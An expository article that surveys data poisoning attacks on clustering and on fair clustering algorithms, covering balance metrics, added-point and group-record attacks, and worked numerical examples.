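# Poisoning attacks on the fairness of clustering and other unsupervised learners

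## Clustering, group balance and data poisoning

Clustering sorts a dataset into groups of similar items. It is the most common form of unsupervised learning, the branch of machine learning that works without labeled examples, and organizations use it to group people such as customers, borrowers, job applicants and students. Since 2017, computer scientists have designed clustering algorithms that give each cluster roughly the same demographic proportions as the whole dataset. A poisoning attack on the fairness of clustering disrupts this balance by adding points to the data or falsifying the recorded sex or age band of some people in it.

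### Grouping points around centers

A clustering algorithm treats each person as a point in space. One census dataset that researchers often use gives each respondent coordinates such as age, education, capital gains and weekly working hours. The analyst picks a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centers and attaches every point to one of them. What counts as a good placement depends on the objective:

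- k-center makes the largest distance between any point and its center as small as possible.
- k-median minimizes the sum of the distances.
- k-means minimizes the sum of the squared distances, with each center at the mean of its cluster.

*Fair Algorithms for Clustering* (Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2019) treats all three as one family, in which the objective raises each distance to a power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. Setting p = 1 gives k-median and p = 2 gives k-means. As p grows without limit, only the largest distance counts, which gives k-center. A single stray point can therefore determine a k-center clustering while barely shifting a k-median one. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard for all three, and no known exact method stays fast on large inputs, so in practice people use approximations. For k-center, a greedy rule starts from any point and repeatedly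 adds the point farthest from the centers chosen so far. The largest distance from any point to its nearest center is then at most twice the optimum.

*Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann, 2026) lists bank lending, recruitment, staff performance, student evaluation and college admissions among the uses of clustering. Customer segmentation is another standard use. Engineers also often add a person's cluster number to their record as an extra feature for other models. If a lender makes one offer per cluster and one cluster is nearly all men, that cluster's offer goes almost entirely to men, whether or not the bank intended this.

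Deleting the sensitive column does not solve this, since income or height may carry much of the same information. Mantuano and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that removing race from a college admissions tool made the top-ranked pool less diverse and did not improve its academic merit. They also illustrate the problem geometrically with 21 points, three clusters and three protected groups (the demographic categories used to measure fairness) of equal size. The optimal k-means solution puts each protected group in its own cluster, and a perfectly mixed solution exists but has a larger sum of squared distances to the cluster centers.

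### Balance and the entropy score

*Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues, 2018; first appeared at a 2017 conference) introduced the standard fairness requirement for clustering, that each protected group have about the same presence in every cluster. The requirement is based on disparate impact, a doctrine in US law under which a decision rule can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even if it never mentions the protected trait. Bera and colleagues add that unequal effects are illegal only when the decision maker cannot justify them.

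Chierichetti and colleagues measured group balance for two groups, red and blue. They divided the smaller group's count by the larger's in each cluster and took the lowest ratio as the score. The highest possible score depends on the data. If a dataset is 30 percent red and 70 percent blue, even a clustering that keeps those proportions in every cluster scores only 3/7, or about 0.43.

Bera and colleagues generalized the score to any number of groups and removed that quirk. Let r be a group's share of the whole dataset and s its share of one cluster. Then

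balance = the minimum, over all clusters and all groups, of min(r/s, s/r).

Taking the smaller of the two fractions penalizes both over-representation and under-representation. The score is 1 when every cluster has the same group proportions as the dataset and 0 when any cluster is missing a group.

If one cluster of 100 people has 80 red and 20 blue, and another has 20 red and 80 blue, each group makes up half the dataset, so r = 0.5. Where a group has 80 percent of a cluster, the fraction is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Where it has 20 percent, the fraction is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The balance is the smaller value, 0.4. The older two-group ratio would give 20/80 = 0.25 for the same clusters, so balance values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

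Balance is a harsh score because a single cluster and a single group determine its value. Entropy, a second score, sums over all clusters instead. *Robust Fair Clustering* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the attack on group records, defines entropy as the sum of −s log s over clusters, averaged over groups. In the example with 80 and 20, each group contributes −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2, which is 0.50 with natural logarithms. Two evenly mixed clusters would give 0.69.

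The entropy score has no fixed maximum. With 31 clusters and two equal groups, perfect mixing scores about 10.7. If one cluster then becomes entirely red and the others don't change, the entropy score falls by about 3 percent while balance falls from 1 to 0. A small drop in entropy under attack can therefore hide the complete loss of a group from a cluster. The formula also leaves out r, each group's share of the dataset. In a dataset that is 90 percent red, a cluster split half and half gets the highest possible score, even though blue's share of that cluster is five times its share of the dataset.

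### How fair clustering algorithms work

A fair clustering algorithm takes as input each point's coordinates and the protected group that the dataset records for it. The usual fairness requirement is a lower and an upper bound on each group's share of each cluster. Bera and colleagues set both bounds with a single looseness parameter. At 0.2, the value they match to the 80 percent rule of US employment practice, a group that forms half the dataset must make up between 40 and 62.5 percent of every cluster. Any clustering within the bounds for this setting has a balance of at least 0.8.

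Under these bounds, a point cannot always be assigned to its nearest center, as it would be in ordinary clustering. In an example from Chierichetti and colleagues, a point x is close to one center but must join the cluster around another because its own neighborhood already has too many points of its color. A fair clustering must therefore specify each point's assignment as well as the centers.

Chierichetti and colleagues produce a fair clustering by first grouping the points into fairlets, small balanced bundles that the algorithm keeps together. Suppose there are as many red points as blue. The algorithm pairs each red point with a blue one so that the longest pair is as short as possible. To find that pairing, it guesses a distance, discards all longer links, checks whether a complete pairing is still possible, and adjusts the guess. It then picks one member of each pair as a stand-in,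 runs an ordinary clustering method on the stand-ins, and assigns each partner to its stand-in's cluster. A cluster made of whole bundles is at least as balanced as its least balanced bundle, so the final clusters are fair. Partners may end up farther from their centers than they would in an ordinary clustering, but no farther than their distance to the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance to the center. When the groups are unequal, each bundle holds one point of the rarer color and several of the other. Finding the best bundles is then NP-hard, so Chierichetti and colleagues approximate them with a network-flow method.

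Three later algorithms matter for the attacks, because Chhabra and colleagues chose them as targets.

*Scalable Fair Clustering* (Backurs, Indyk and colleagues, 2019) introduces scalable fairlet decomposition (SFD), which speeds up the bundling step. That step's running time had previously grown at least with the square of the number of points. SFD lays nested grids over the data to form a tree of ever smaller cells, and bundles points inside small cells wherever the colors allow it. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of points. SFD handles only two groups, works with the k-median objective, and guarantees a minimum ratio between the two groups in every cluster.

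The fair k-center algorithm in *KFC* (Harb and Lam, 2020) starts from the greedy centers. For a given radius, a linear program (an optimization with linear constraints) determines how many points of each group each center should receive from each region. The algorithm searches for the smallest radius at which a solution exists, then assigns individual points at random in the proportions found. Because this assignment is random, the bounds on each group's share of a cluster hold on average but not in every run. In tests on six datasets, the median violation was at most two points, and the worst single run missed a bound by eight points.

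*Guarantees for Spectral Clustering with Fairness Constraints* (Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues, 2019) presents fair spectral clustering (FSC). Ordinary spectral clustering links similar points in a graph and uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from that graph to look for clusters with few links between them. FSC adds a linear constraint which, for a true clustering, is equivalent to requiring that each group make up the same share of every cluster as of the whole dataset. But the method relaxes the problem to arbitrary real numbers, where the equivalence is no longer exact, and then uses k-means to turn the solution into clusters. Kleindessner and colleagues state that in general nothing guarantees how fair the output is, though they prove that the method recovers a fair clustering, with few errors, on random graphs that contain one.

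Later work has mostly reduced running time and the loss in clustering quality caused by enforcing balance. *Fair Clustering via Alignment* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses an identity for k-means: if a red point x and a blue point y must share a center m, their average squared distance to m equals |x − y|²/4 plus the squared distance from their midpoint to m. One can therefore run ordinary k-means on the midpoints and add a separate term for the distance between the points in each pair. Fairlet methods fix the pairs before finding centers, but this method alternates between the two steps, re-pairing the points each time the centers move. It uses weighted matching where the groups differ in size. The table gives its results on three public datasets, listing the older two-group ratio and then the average squared distance to the center.

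| Dataset, groups (best possible ratio) | Ordinary k-means | SFD | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex (0.494) | 0.223, cost 0.295 | 0.489, cost 0.534 | 0.493, cost 0.328 |
| Bank, by marital status (0.649) | 0.325, cost 0.208 | 0.632, cost 0.410 | 0.645, cost 0.264 |
| Census, by sex (0.969) | 0.024, cost 0.403 | 0.937, cost 1.015 | 0.962, cost 0.477 |

In the Census row, the worst cluster from ordinary clustering has about 42 times as many people of one sex as the other, though the dataset has nearly equal numbers of each. Alignment repairs this imbalance while raising the clustering cost by 18 percent, compared with 152 percent for SFD. Mantuano and colleagues report a method that handles nearly 2.5 million records in 99.7 percent less time than SFD and produces better clusters.

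All of these methods are limited by the group records they receive. Their guarantees, whether firm (SFD), on average (KFC) or only for certain random graphs (FSC), concern the group shares in those records across all the points supplied. Duppala, Luque and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets*, point out that this assumes complete knowledge of who belongs to which group. Lenders may be legally barred from asking about group membership, advertisers often guess it with a model, and some people misreport it.

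Suppose an algorithm returns two clusters of 100 records, each with 50 red and 50 blue, for a balance of 1. If an attacker contributed 20 of the records in each cluster, all labeled blue in the first and red in the second, the remaining people split into 50 red and 30 blue in the first cluster and 30 red and 50 blue in the second. Their balance is 0.75, even though the algorithm met its specification exactly.

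### Poisoning

Poisoning means tampering with the data a learning algorithm is fitted to, rather than with the algorithm or its results. Two kinds of poisoning attack on fair clustering are known. An added-point attack inserts new points to move the clusters. A record attack changes the group records of some existing points but not their coordinates. The poison budget is the number or fraction of points or records that the attacker may add or change, and a claim about damage means little without it. The honest points are those the attacker does not control.

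Attacks also differ in the attacker's knowledge and access. A white-box attacker knows the algorithm and the data, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the resulting clusters. Chhabra and colleagues study a nearly black-box attack, in which the attacker has partial knowledge of the dataset and does not know the algorithm but can query it repeatedly.

Either way, the attacker faces a two-level optimization problem, with one problem nested inside another. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison that minimizes the fairness score of the honest points. That score depends on the clusters, which the algorithm finds by solving the inner problem of minimizing distance subject to its share bounds on the poisoned data. Changing one record can therefore move people whose records the attacker never touched into different clusters. Testing each candidate also takes a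 lot of computation, since the clustering must run again every time. Such problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, and a black-box attacker has no formula for the inner problem from which to compute a direction of improvement. The attacker is left with organized trial and error, which means proposing a set of changes, querying the algorithm, scoring the result, and using the score to propose better changes.

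An evaluator can poison a classifier's training set and then measure the damage on clean test data. Clustering has no separate test set, because the algorithm labels the same points it is fitted to, including the poisoned ones. A fairness score computed on all the points can mislead in both directions. An attacker could drive the overall balance to 0 by planting a remote cluster of fake red points that affects nobody else. The overall balance could also stay at 1 while real people lose out, as in the example of the two clusters of 100. Chhabra and colleagues therefore let the algorithm cluster all the points, then compute the fairness score only on those whose records the attacker doesn't control.

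## How an attack on fairness differs from an attack on cluster quality

Researchers were attacking clusterings for years before anyone attacked their fairness. In the older work, they tested only whether an attacker could make the clusters wrong. They measured success by how far the result moved from the clustering of the clean data, which doesn't take protected groups into account.

### Attacks on cluster quality

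The problem came up in computer security. Analysts cluster malware samples by behavior to find new families, and they collect the samples from the open internet, where anyone can plant one. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, defined poisoning as adding a limited number of points so that the clustering of the original points changes as much as possible. They write a clustering as a matrix Y with a row for each point and a column for each cluster, and put a 1 wherever a point belongs to a cluster. In the product YYᵀ, the entry for two points is 1 if they share a cluster and 0 otherwise. The attacker then maximizes

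d(Y, Y′) = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖,

where Y is the clustering before the attack, Y′ the clustering after it, and the bars denote the Frobenius norm (square every entry, add them up, take the root). With ordinary clusters this is the square root of the number of entries that differ, so every pair of original points that the poison joins or separates adds to the attacker's score.

The attack was tried on single-linkage hierarchical clustering, which starts with every point as its own cluster and keeps merging the two clusters whose nearest members are closest. The analyst then cuts the resulting tree at some height to get the clusters. Because only the nearest pair counts, one point placed in the gap between two clusters can join them. The attack tries a point in each gap where the cut separates clusters, keeps the one that does the most damage, and repeats.

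On 990 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6, about two planted images were enough to split three clean clusters into 100, the most the test allowed. Images with random pixels did no damage because the algorithm put each one in its own cluster. On 475 malware samples, 25 planted points raised the number of clusters from about 9 to between 20 and 25. If anything, these figures are low, because Biggio and colleagues let the algorithm choose whichever cut stayed closest to the original clustering. A later attack by the same group merged clusters instead. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that 5 percent poison made the malware tool Malheur combine its 40 clusters into one.

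These attacks assumed an attacker who knows everything about the system. In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019) assumed an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm and can alter only one existing point. The attack picks the point in one cluster nearest the center of the other, then searches for the change that most increases Biggio's distance without making the point look like an outlier. In a set of 363 handwritten 4s and 1s, altering one image of a 4 moved 24 images into the cluster of 1s. The effect varied a lot with the data, and only two images moved in a set of 400 2s and 3s from another collection.

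Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, let the attacker alter many points at once. They use a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate changes and favors those that score best. It minimizes the similarity between the clusterings before and after the attack, plus a penalty equal to the number of altered features times the largest single alteration, using 110 queries to the clustering algorithm. On the 2s and 3s, this search altered about 30 pixels of one image and moved 12 images. The earlier attack, with the same cap on how far any pixel could change, altered 413 pixels to move two.

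In their larger tests, Cinà and colleagues measured similarity by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 when two clusterings agree no more than expected by chance. The score fell steadily as they altered more points or made stronger alterations. Because the score covers all points, some of that fall comes from the altered points changing cluster. Biggio's distance excludes the attacker's points.

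Re-clustering the whole dataset for every query becomes slow on large data. Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024), in *Sonic*, removed most of that cost. Their attacker solves

minimize φ(C(D), C(D′)) + λ‖ε‖₀, with no feature changing by more than δ,

where D is the clean data, D′ the data after the attacker adds the changes ε to a few points, C the clustering algorithm, φ the AMI, and ‖ε‖₀ the number of altered features. The constant λ sets how much the attacker cares about altering few of them. Since most of the data never changes, Sonic clusters the untouched points once and then only inserts the altered ones, using a fast algorithm that approximates the real target, HDBSCAN\* (a method that looks for dense regions). The damage closely matched that of attacking HDBSCAN\* directly. With 1 percent of the points altered, Sonic ran 27 times faster on handwritten digits and 84 times faster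 on a larger set of photographs.

Villani and colleagues also tested the poisoned digits on algorithms that the attack had not targeted. With 1 percent of the points altered, single linkage fell to an AMI of 0.04, but three other hierarchical methods, which don't merge clusters based only on their nearest pair of points, stayed at 0.99 or above. When 10 percent of the points were altered, and more strongly, those three fell to 0.69. Biggio and colleagues had already warned in 2013 that single linkage was probably easy to attack and that methods based on averages might be more robust.

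Two later works still study attacks on cluster quality. In one, *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, Zheng and Li (2025) examine convex clustering, which gives each point its own center, pulls the centers together, and groups the points whose centers coincide. They derive conditions under which a disturbance leaves the clusters unchanged. In their tests, moderate disturbances did not change the clustering, and larger ones changed it in steps. They also found that a measure based on the Rand index, the share of pairs on which two clusterings agree, works as an attacker's objective, while normalized mutual information (NMI), an older measure related to AMI, does not.

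*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on neural networks that learn to put differently cropped and recolored copies of an image in the same cluster. The attacker stamps a small patch on 5 to 20 percent of the training images. The patch survives the cropping and recoloring, so the network learns it as a feature. After training, the network sorts new images, which k-means does not do in the attacks studied in this literature. The poisoned network sorts clean images about as well as before but misplaces those that carry the patch. A quality check on clean images can therefore miss the attack, but the harm is still a loss of quality, and a check on patched images would detect it.

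### How the two aims come apart

An attack that maximizes the change in the clusters affects balance only by accident, and can even improve it. Take the two clusters from the background section, one with 80 red and 20 blue people and the other with 20 red and 80 blue, whose balance is 0.4. Suppose each cluster fits in a disc of radius 1, the middles of the discs are 10 units apart, and the algorithm is k-center with k = 2 and centers chosen from the data. The attacker adds one point 100 units away from everyone.

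If both centers stay among the people, the fake point is about 100 units from its center. If one center goes to the fake point, the other serves all 200 people, and nobody is more than 12 units from it. K-center therefore puts a center at the fake point and merges the two clusters. The greedy rule does the same, because the fake point is the farthest from whichever person it starts with.

The largest distance from a person to a center rises from at most 2 to as much as 12, and the AMI with the original clustering is 0, so this is a complete success as an attack on quality. But the merged cluster has 100 red and 100 blue people, so the balance of the original points rises from 0.4 to 1. The fake point's own cluster contains no original points and doesn't count toward this balance. A k-median algorithm would resist this point, because leaving it far from any center adds only about 100 to the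 sum of distances, while merging the clusters adds at least 600.

The example follows from a general rule. Merging two clusters can never lower the balance, because a group's share of the merged cluster always lies between its shares of the original two. By the same reasoning, splitting a cluster can never raise the balance, and a cluster of one person has a balance of 0. If Malheur's 40 clusters had held people, the attack that merged them would have produced perfect balance and a useless clustering. The attack that split the digits into 100 clusters would have lowered the balance. A quality attack may therefore help or hurt fairness, depending on how it damages the clusters. Chhabra and colleagues give this as their reason for not reusing quality attacks in their 2022 work on group records.

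Fairness can also fall sharply while quality scores barely change. Suppose 1,000 people, half red and half blue, form two clusters of 490 and one of 20, all evenly mixed. If the ten blue members of the small cluster move to a neighboring one, the balance falls from 1 to 0. But 990 people stay where they were, about 1 percent of all pairs change, and accuracy against known classes can shift by at most one percentage point. Accuracy, NMI and the distance to the centers don't use group records, so an operator who checks only these scores would miss the attack. In the real record attacks, quality scores likewise moved little and sometimes rose.

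### Three choices that define a fairness attack

An attack depends on three choices besides its goal. The first is whether the attacker can add new points, change the features of existing points, or change their group records. Neither of the known fairness attacks changes features, but doing so would require little invention. The genetic search of Cinà and colleagues needs only a number to minimize, so it could minimize balance instead of AMI.

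The next choice is which points to include when measuring balance. In *Fairness Degrading Adversarial Attacks Against Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra, Singla and Mohapatra (2021) add points to the data for ordinary k-median and measure balance on the original points only. They argue that a generated data point cannot have an ethnicity, and that if it could, the attacker would only need to plant points with false labels, which is no longer a clustering problem. For record attacks, leaving out the people whose records the attacker controls is harder to justify, since a person whose recorded age band is false still has an age and is still treated according to their cluster. Measuring balance by everyone's true group would include these people, but the evaluator would need to know those groups.

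An ordinary clustering algorithm does not use group records, so changing them does not affect its clusters. A record attack therefore makes sense only against a fair clustering algorithm. Adding points can work against either kind, but a fair algorithm needs a group record for each new point, so the attacker must choose a false group as well as a position. The 40 fake records in the background section's example combined false groups with chosen positions in this way. An ordinary algorithm also does not guarantee balance, and on some data it has almost none to lose, as with the ratio of 0.024 on the Census data, whereas an attack on a fair algorithm undoes the property for which the operator chose it.

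The table puts the attacks side by side.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows | Target | What the attacker tries to worsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges, Biggio and colleagues | Adds points | Everything | Single linkage | Grouping of the original points |
| One moved point, Chhabra and colleagues | Features of one point | Data and a rough distance measure; can query | Any algorithm, two separable clusters | Grouping of all points |
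| Genetic search, Cinà and colleagues | Features of some points | Data; can query | Any algorithm | Grouping of all points |
| Sonic, Villani and colleagues | Features of some points | Data and algorithm | Density-based and hierarchical | Grouping of all points |
| Added-point attack, Chhabra and colleagues | Adds points | Data, algorithm and fairness score | Ordinary k-median | Balance of the original points |
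| Record attack, Chhabra and colleagues | Group records | Part of the data; can query | Fair clustering algorithms | Balance of points with untouched records |

Poisoning attacks can also make classifiers less fair, where the harm depends on labels. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, add training examples whose label matches their protected group, while trying to keep overall accuracy high. They then measure the gaps between groups in the rate of favorable predictions and in true and false positive rates. Clustering has no favorable label and no error rate, so a fairness attack on it can only be judged by who is grouped together.

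## Adding points to move the cluster centers

At a 2021 NeurIPS workshop, Chhabra and colleagues presented an attack that adds points to a dataset to make its clustering less fair. They knew of no earlier fairness attack on clustering and described theirs as a first step. It targets ordinary k-median clustering in which every center must be a data point. The attacker has white-box access, so they can test the whole attack on their own computer before submitting any points.

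### Choosing unfair centers and planting copies on them

Let X be the honest points and A the points that the attacker adds. The attack is a two-level problem:

minimize balance(X, S) over A, where S is the set of k centers that the solver returns for X and A together.

The score leaves out the added points, so they can affect it only by changing the centers. Chhabra and colleagues therefore first look for a set of unfair centers, and then for added points that make the solver return that set.

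The search for unfair centers starts with k data points as centers, assigns every honest point to the nearest one and computes the balance. It then tries replacing one center with another data point, keeps the replacement if the balance falls, and stops when no replacement lowers it. With 1,000 points and two centers, there are 1,996 replacements to try in each round. The search doesn't try to keep points close to their centers, so the centers it finds may be poor by the standard of k-median. It can also get stuck, because balance depends only on the worst cluster, and a replacement that makes another cluster less fair doesn't lower the balance until that cluster becomes the worst.

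Next, the attacker adds copies of the chosen unfair centers to the dataset and runs a greedy k-median solver on the result. If the solver returns different centers, the attacker adds more copies and runs it again. Each copy lies at distance 0 from the center it duplicates, so it adds nothing to the k-median objective for the unfair centers, but it increases the objective for every set that lacks that center.

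A short calculation gives the number of copies needed. Let L(S) be the sum of the distances from the honest points to their nearest centers in S. Let B be the unfair set, and suppose the attacker puts m copies on each of its centers. The cost of B remains L(B). The cost of any other set S rises to L(S) plus m times the sum, over the centers b in B, of d(b, S), the distance from b to the nearest center in S. So B becomes the cheapest choice once

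m · Σ d(b, S) > L(B) − L(S) for every other set S.

If the k centers in B are distinct, any other set of k centers leaves out at least one of them, so the sum on the left is positive. Enough copies will therefore make any such B optimal, however bad it is for the honest points. The number of copies needed depends on how much worse B is for those points than the other sets are, and on how far its centers are from theirs.

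The inequality also explains why the attacker plants copies instead of points halfway between two clusters. Adding a point z gives B an advantage over S of d(z, S) − d(z, B). By the triangle inequality, this is at most d(b, S), where b is the center in B nearest to z, and a copy placed on b achieves that maximum. So once the attacker has chosen B, no location does better against a given rival S than the best of B's centers.

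### A rectangle with four piles

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people, with 250 at each corner of a rectangle of height 1 and width *W* > 1. The people at the top corners are red and those at the bottom corners are blue. There are *k* = 2 centers, which must be data points, so they can only be at corners. The attacker adds *a* copies of the data point at each left corner.

| Centers | Clusters | Cost before | Cost after | Balance |
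|---|---|---|---|---|
| One on the left, one on the right | Left and right | 500 | 500 + a | 1 |
| Both on the left | Top and bottom | 500W | 500W | 0 |
| Both on the right | Top and bottom | 500W | (500 + 2a)W | 0 |

On the clean data, the left/right split gives a smaller total distance, because half the people are at distance 1 from their center instead of W. It is also perfectly fair. Once a exceeds 500(W − 1), the two left corners become the best centers, and each cluster contains people of only one color.

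At W = 1.01 the threshold is 5, so six copies on each left corner are enough. These twelve added points, 1.2 percent of the dataset, reduce the balance from 1 to 0. At W = 1.5 the attacker needs 251 copies on each corner, a total of 502, which is about half the number of real points. The two datasets look alike and have the same balance before the attack, but the attack needs about 42 times as many added points on the wider rectangle.

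*Clustering Oligarchies* (Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2013) gives a general account of how small sets of points can change the way all the other points are clustered. It notes that if two very different clusterings have nearly the same cost, adding a single point may change which one is chosen. A remote point is less useful for attacking fairness because it forces clusters to merge, and merging can't lower the balance.

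An attacker who can only copy existing points can need to add more of them, and Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge the fixed locations as a limitation. In the rectangle with W = 1.5, suppose the attacker invents 167 people at the middle of the top edge and 167 at the middle of the bottom edge. If the centers are at those two places, each honest person travels 0.75, for a total of 750. The best alternative puts the centers at two diagonally opposite corners, where the honest people travel a total of 500 and the invented ones 250.5. The solver should therefore choose the midpoints, and the balance falls to 0 with 334 added points instead of 502. Copies are the best way to force a particular set of centers, but a different set may produce the same unfair clusters with fewer added points.

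Adding points can also make a clustering fairer, as Chhabra, Singla and Mohapatra (2022) show in *Fair Clustering Using Antidote Data*. If the rectangle has W = 0.99, ordinary k-median separates red from blue, because the k-median objective is 495 for that clustering and 500 for the fair split. Adding six copies of the point at each top corner raises the objective for the segregated clusters to almost 501 and leaves the fair split at 500, so k-median chooses the fair split.

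### Results on three datasets

Chhabra and colleagues tested the attack on three public datasets, Bank, Creditcard and Adult. The balance fell to 0 in every case they attacked. The table shows how many points this took, as a percentage of the dataset.

| Dataset | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.22% | 4.2% |
| Creditcard | 0.67% | 3% |
| Adult | 6% | No attack needed, balance already 0 |

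The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the experiments set no limit on how much data the attack could add. The attack adds copies until the solver returns the attacker's chosen centers. With an exact solver, the inequality above ensures that this eventually happens, so the attack succeeds whenever the swap search has found centers with a balance of 0. The experiments mainly measure how much data the attack must add, which varied 27-fold between Bank and Adult at k = 2.

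The attack on Bank added only 0.22 percent more points, which suggests that the fair and unfair clusterings were nearly tied in cost. If the solver had found the true optimum each time, each added point could have raised the cost of the fair centers by at most the largest distance in the data. The average honest person would then be farther from their center in the unfair clustering by at most 0.22 percent of that distance. An operator comparing the two clusterings by cost would have had almost no reason to prefer the fair one. Its balance was partly luck, and ordinary variation in who enters the dataset might have removed it without an attacker.

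Moving from two clusters to four raised the number of copies the attacker had to add 19-fold on Bank and about 4.5-fold on Creditcard. One likely reason is that the copies must give the unfair set of centers a lower k-median objective than any other set, and there are far more sets of four centers than of two. Four clusters are not always safer, because on Adult, ordinary k-median with four clusters already left some group out of a cluster without any added points.

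Balance is 0 if any cluster lacks a group, whether that cluster holds half the dataset or a handful of people. The swap search does not favor large clusters, so two attacks in the table could both reach a balance of 0 and affect very different numbers of people.

Piles of identical records are also easy to spot. In a dataset of 10,000 people, a budget of 0.22 percent allows 22 invented people, so an attacker who divides them equally between two records adds 11 copies of each. A count of duplicates would show them, unless the data is so coarse that many real people share the same values. But the attacker could scatter the copies slightly. By the triangle inequality, a copy moved a distance ε away from its center loses at most 2ε of its pull. In the rectangle, where each copy has a pull of 1, a shift of 0.05 leaves a pull of at least 0.9, so the attacker needs only about a tenth more points.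 Removing outliers would not help much either, because the added points sit among real people.

### What the two theorems cover

Chhabra and colleagues support the attack with two theorems. Theorem 4.1 depends on a property of the greedy solver, which builds the set of centers one at a time and always adds the point that reduces the total distance most. The first center poses a difficulty, because a clustering with no centers has no defined cost from which to measure a reduction. The remedy is a phantom center, an imaginary point at least as far from everyone as any real point is. At the start everyone belongs to the phantom. The objective becomes the reduction in cost,

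f(S) = L(phantom alone) − L(S and the phantom together).

Once S contains a real center, no point is closer to the phantom than to its nearest center in S, so the S that maximizes f also minimizes the ordinary k-median cost.

This modified objective is submodular, so it has diminishing returns. Adding a center to a small set of centers reduces the loss at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one, because the larger set may already have centers near some of the same people. If f is submodular, never negative, and never falls when a center is added, the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value. Nemhauser and colleagues proved this guarantee in 1978, and *Distributed Submodular Maximization* (Mirzasoleiman, Karbasi and colleagues, 2014) describes both the guarantee and the phantom.

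Theorem 4.1 bounds this modified objective, as Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge, but the bound gives little information about the clusters that a user would get. Suppose the rectangle has W = 1.01 and 12 added points, and the phantom is 1.42 from every point, the length of the diagonal. With the phantom as the only center, the objective is about 1,438. The unfair centers reduce this by about 933 and the fair ones by about 932. A solver could return either set and far exceed the 63 percent guarantee, so the guarantee does not ensure that it returns the unfair set, as the attack requires.

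The guarantee also does not carry over to the total distance itself. Suppose 100 people are at −1 on a line, one is at 0 and 100 are at +1, with k = 2. The greedy solver first picks 0, which gives a total distance of 200, because either end would give 201. It then adds one of the ends, which lowers the total to 100. The best centers are the two ends, with a total of 1. If the solver is scored by how much it reduces the total from that of a phantom center 2 units from everyone, it achieves 302 of a possible 401, or 75 percent, even though its total distance is 100 times the optimum. Chrobak, Kenyon and Young note in *The Reverse Greedy Algorithm for the Metric k-Median Problem* that this factor can grow in proportion to the number of points.

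Practical solvers usually follow the greedy pass with a search for better centers. The standard method, Partitioning Around Medoids (PAM), keeps swapping centers for non-centers as long as this lowers the cost, as Lenssen and Schubert (2023) explain in *Sparse Partitioning Around Medoids*. In the line example, one swap replaces 0 with the missing end and lowers the cost to 1. The attack stops adding copies when the greedy pass returns the unfair centers, so a later swap could undo the result. FasterPAM, a newer variant by Lenssen and Schubert's group, starts from random centers instead of a greedy pass.

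None of this preserves the fair clustering in the rectangle example. With more than 500(W − 1) copies on each left corner, the greedy solver picks one left corner and then the other. Those centers are optimal for the enlarged data, so no swap improves on them. On real data, an attacker could get the same assurance by running the full solver in the test, but this takes more computation. PAM's greedy pass already requires the distance between every pair of points, and each round of swaps takes time proportional to k times the square of the number of non-centers.

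Theorem 4.2 assumes that the clusters are well separated, which makes the data hardest to attack by adding points. Suppose the distance between clusters is larger than the distance between any two members of the same cluster. As long as each cluster contains a center, everyone's nearest center is in their own cluster, and the clusters stay the same. To change them, the attacker has to put two centers in one cluster and leave another with none. This takes many invented people, because everyone in the cluster without a center is then assigned to a center across the gap. In the rectangle example, the number needed rises with W, and at W = 3 it is 2,002, twice the number of real people.

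Ackerman and colleagues prove an upper bound on the fraction of pairs of people that a small added set can join or separate under k-means, k-median and the variant with centers at data points. The bound falls as the clusters become better separated and the added set becomes smaller, but it never drops below 2/k. It therefore offers little protection with two or four clusters, the settings that Chhabra and colleagues tested, because it allows every pair to change with two clusters and half of them with four.

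The attacks that need few added points thus work on data that don't meet the theorem's assumption of well-separated clusters. Twelve points are enough in the rectangle at W = 1.01 because the left and right clusters are barely separated, and the small number needed on Bank suggests that its clusters weren't well separated either. For such data, the evidence for the attack comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

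### Invented points with a group record

In the 2021 work, the attacker's points have no recorded group, because Chhabra and colleagues did not want the attacker to succeed just by giving the points false groups. In the rectangle example, if 500 invented points at the top left corner counted as red, the left cluster would be 75 percent red and the right cluster 50 percent, in a dataset that is two-thirds red. The balance would fall from 1 to about 0.67, even though no real person had changed clusters.

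The attack targeted ordinary k-median, which has no fairness guarantee, and Chhabra and colleagues note that fair algorithms remain untested. Chan and Tong likewise leave fairness-trained classifiers to future work.

One fair algorithm, by Bera and colleagues, runs an ordinary clustering algorithm, keeps its centers, and then reassigns people to those centers to minimize total distance within the bounds on each group's share. If the groups don't overlap, the result misses a bound by at most three people. Suppose the attacker adds the 12 points to the rectangle at W = 1.01, recording the top ones as red and the bottom ones as blue. The ordinary algorithm then puts both centers on the left. If the operator requires each cluster to be close to half red and half blue, the reassignment step sends the top right pile to the bottom center and the bottom right pile to the top center. The real people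 keep a balance of 1, but the total distance rises from 500 to about 711, so under the fairness bounds the attack damages cluster quality instead of balance.

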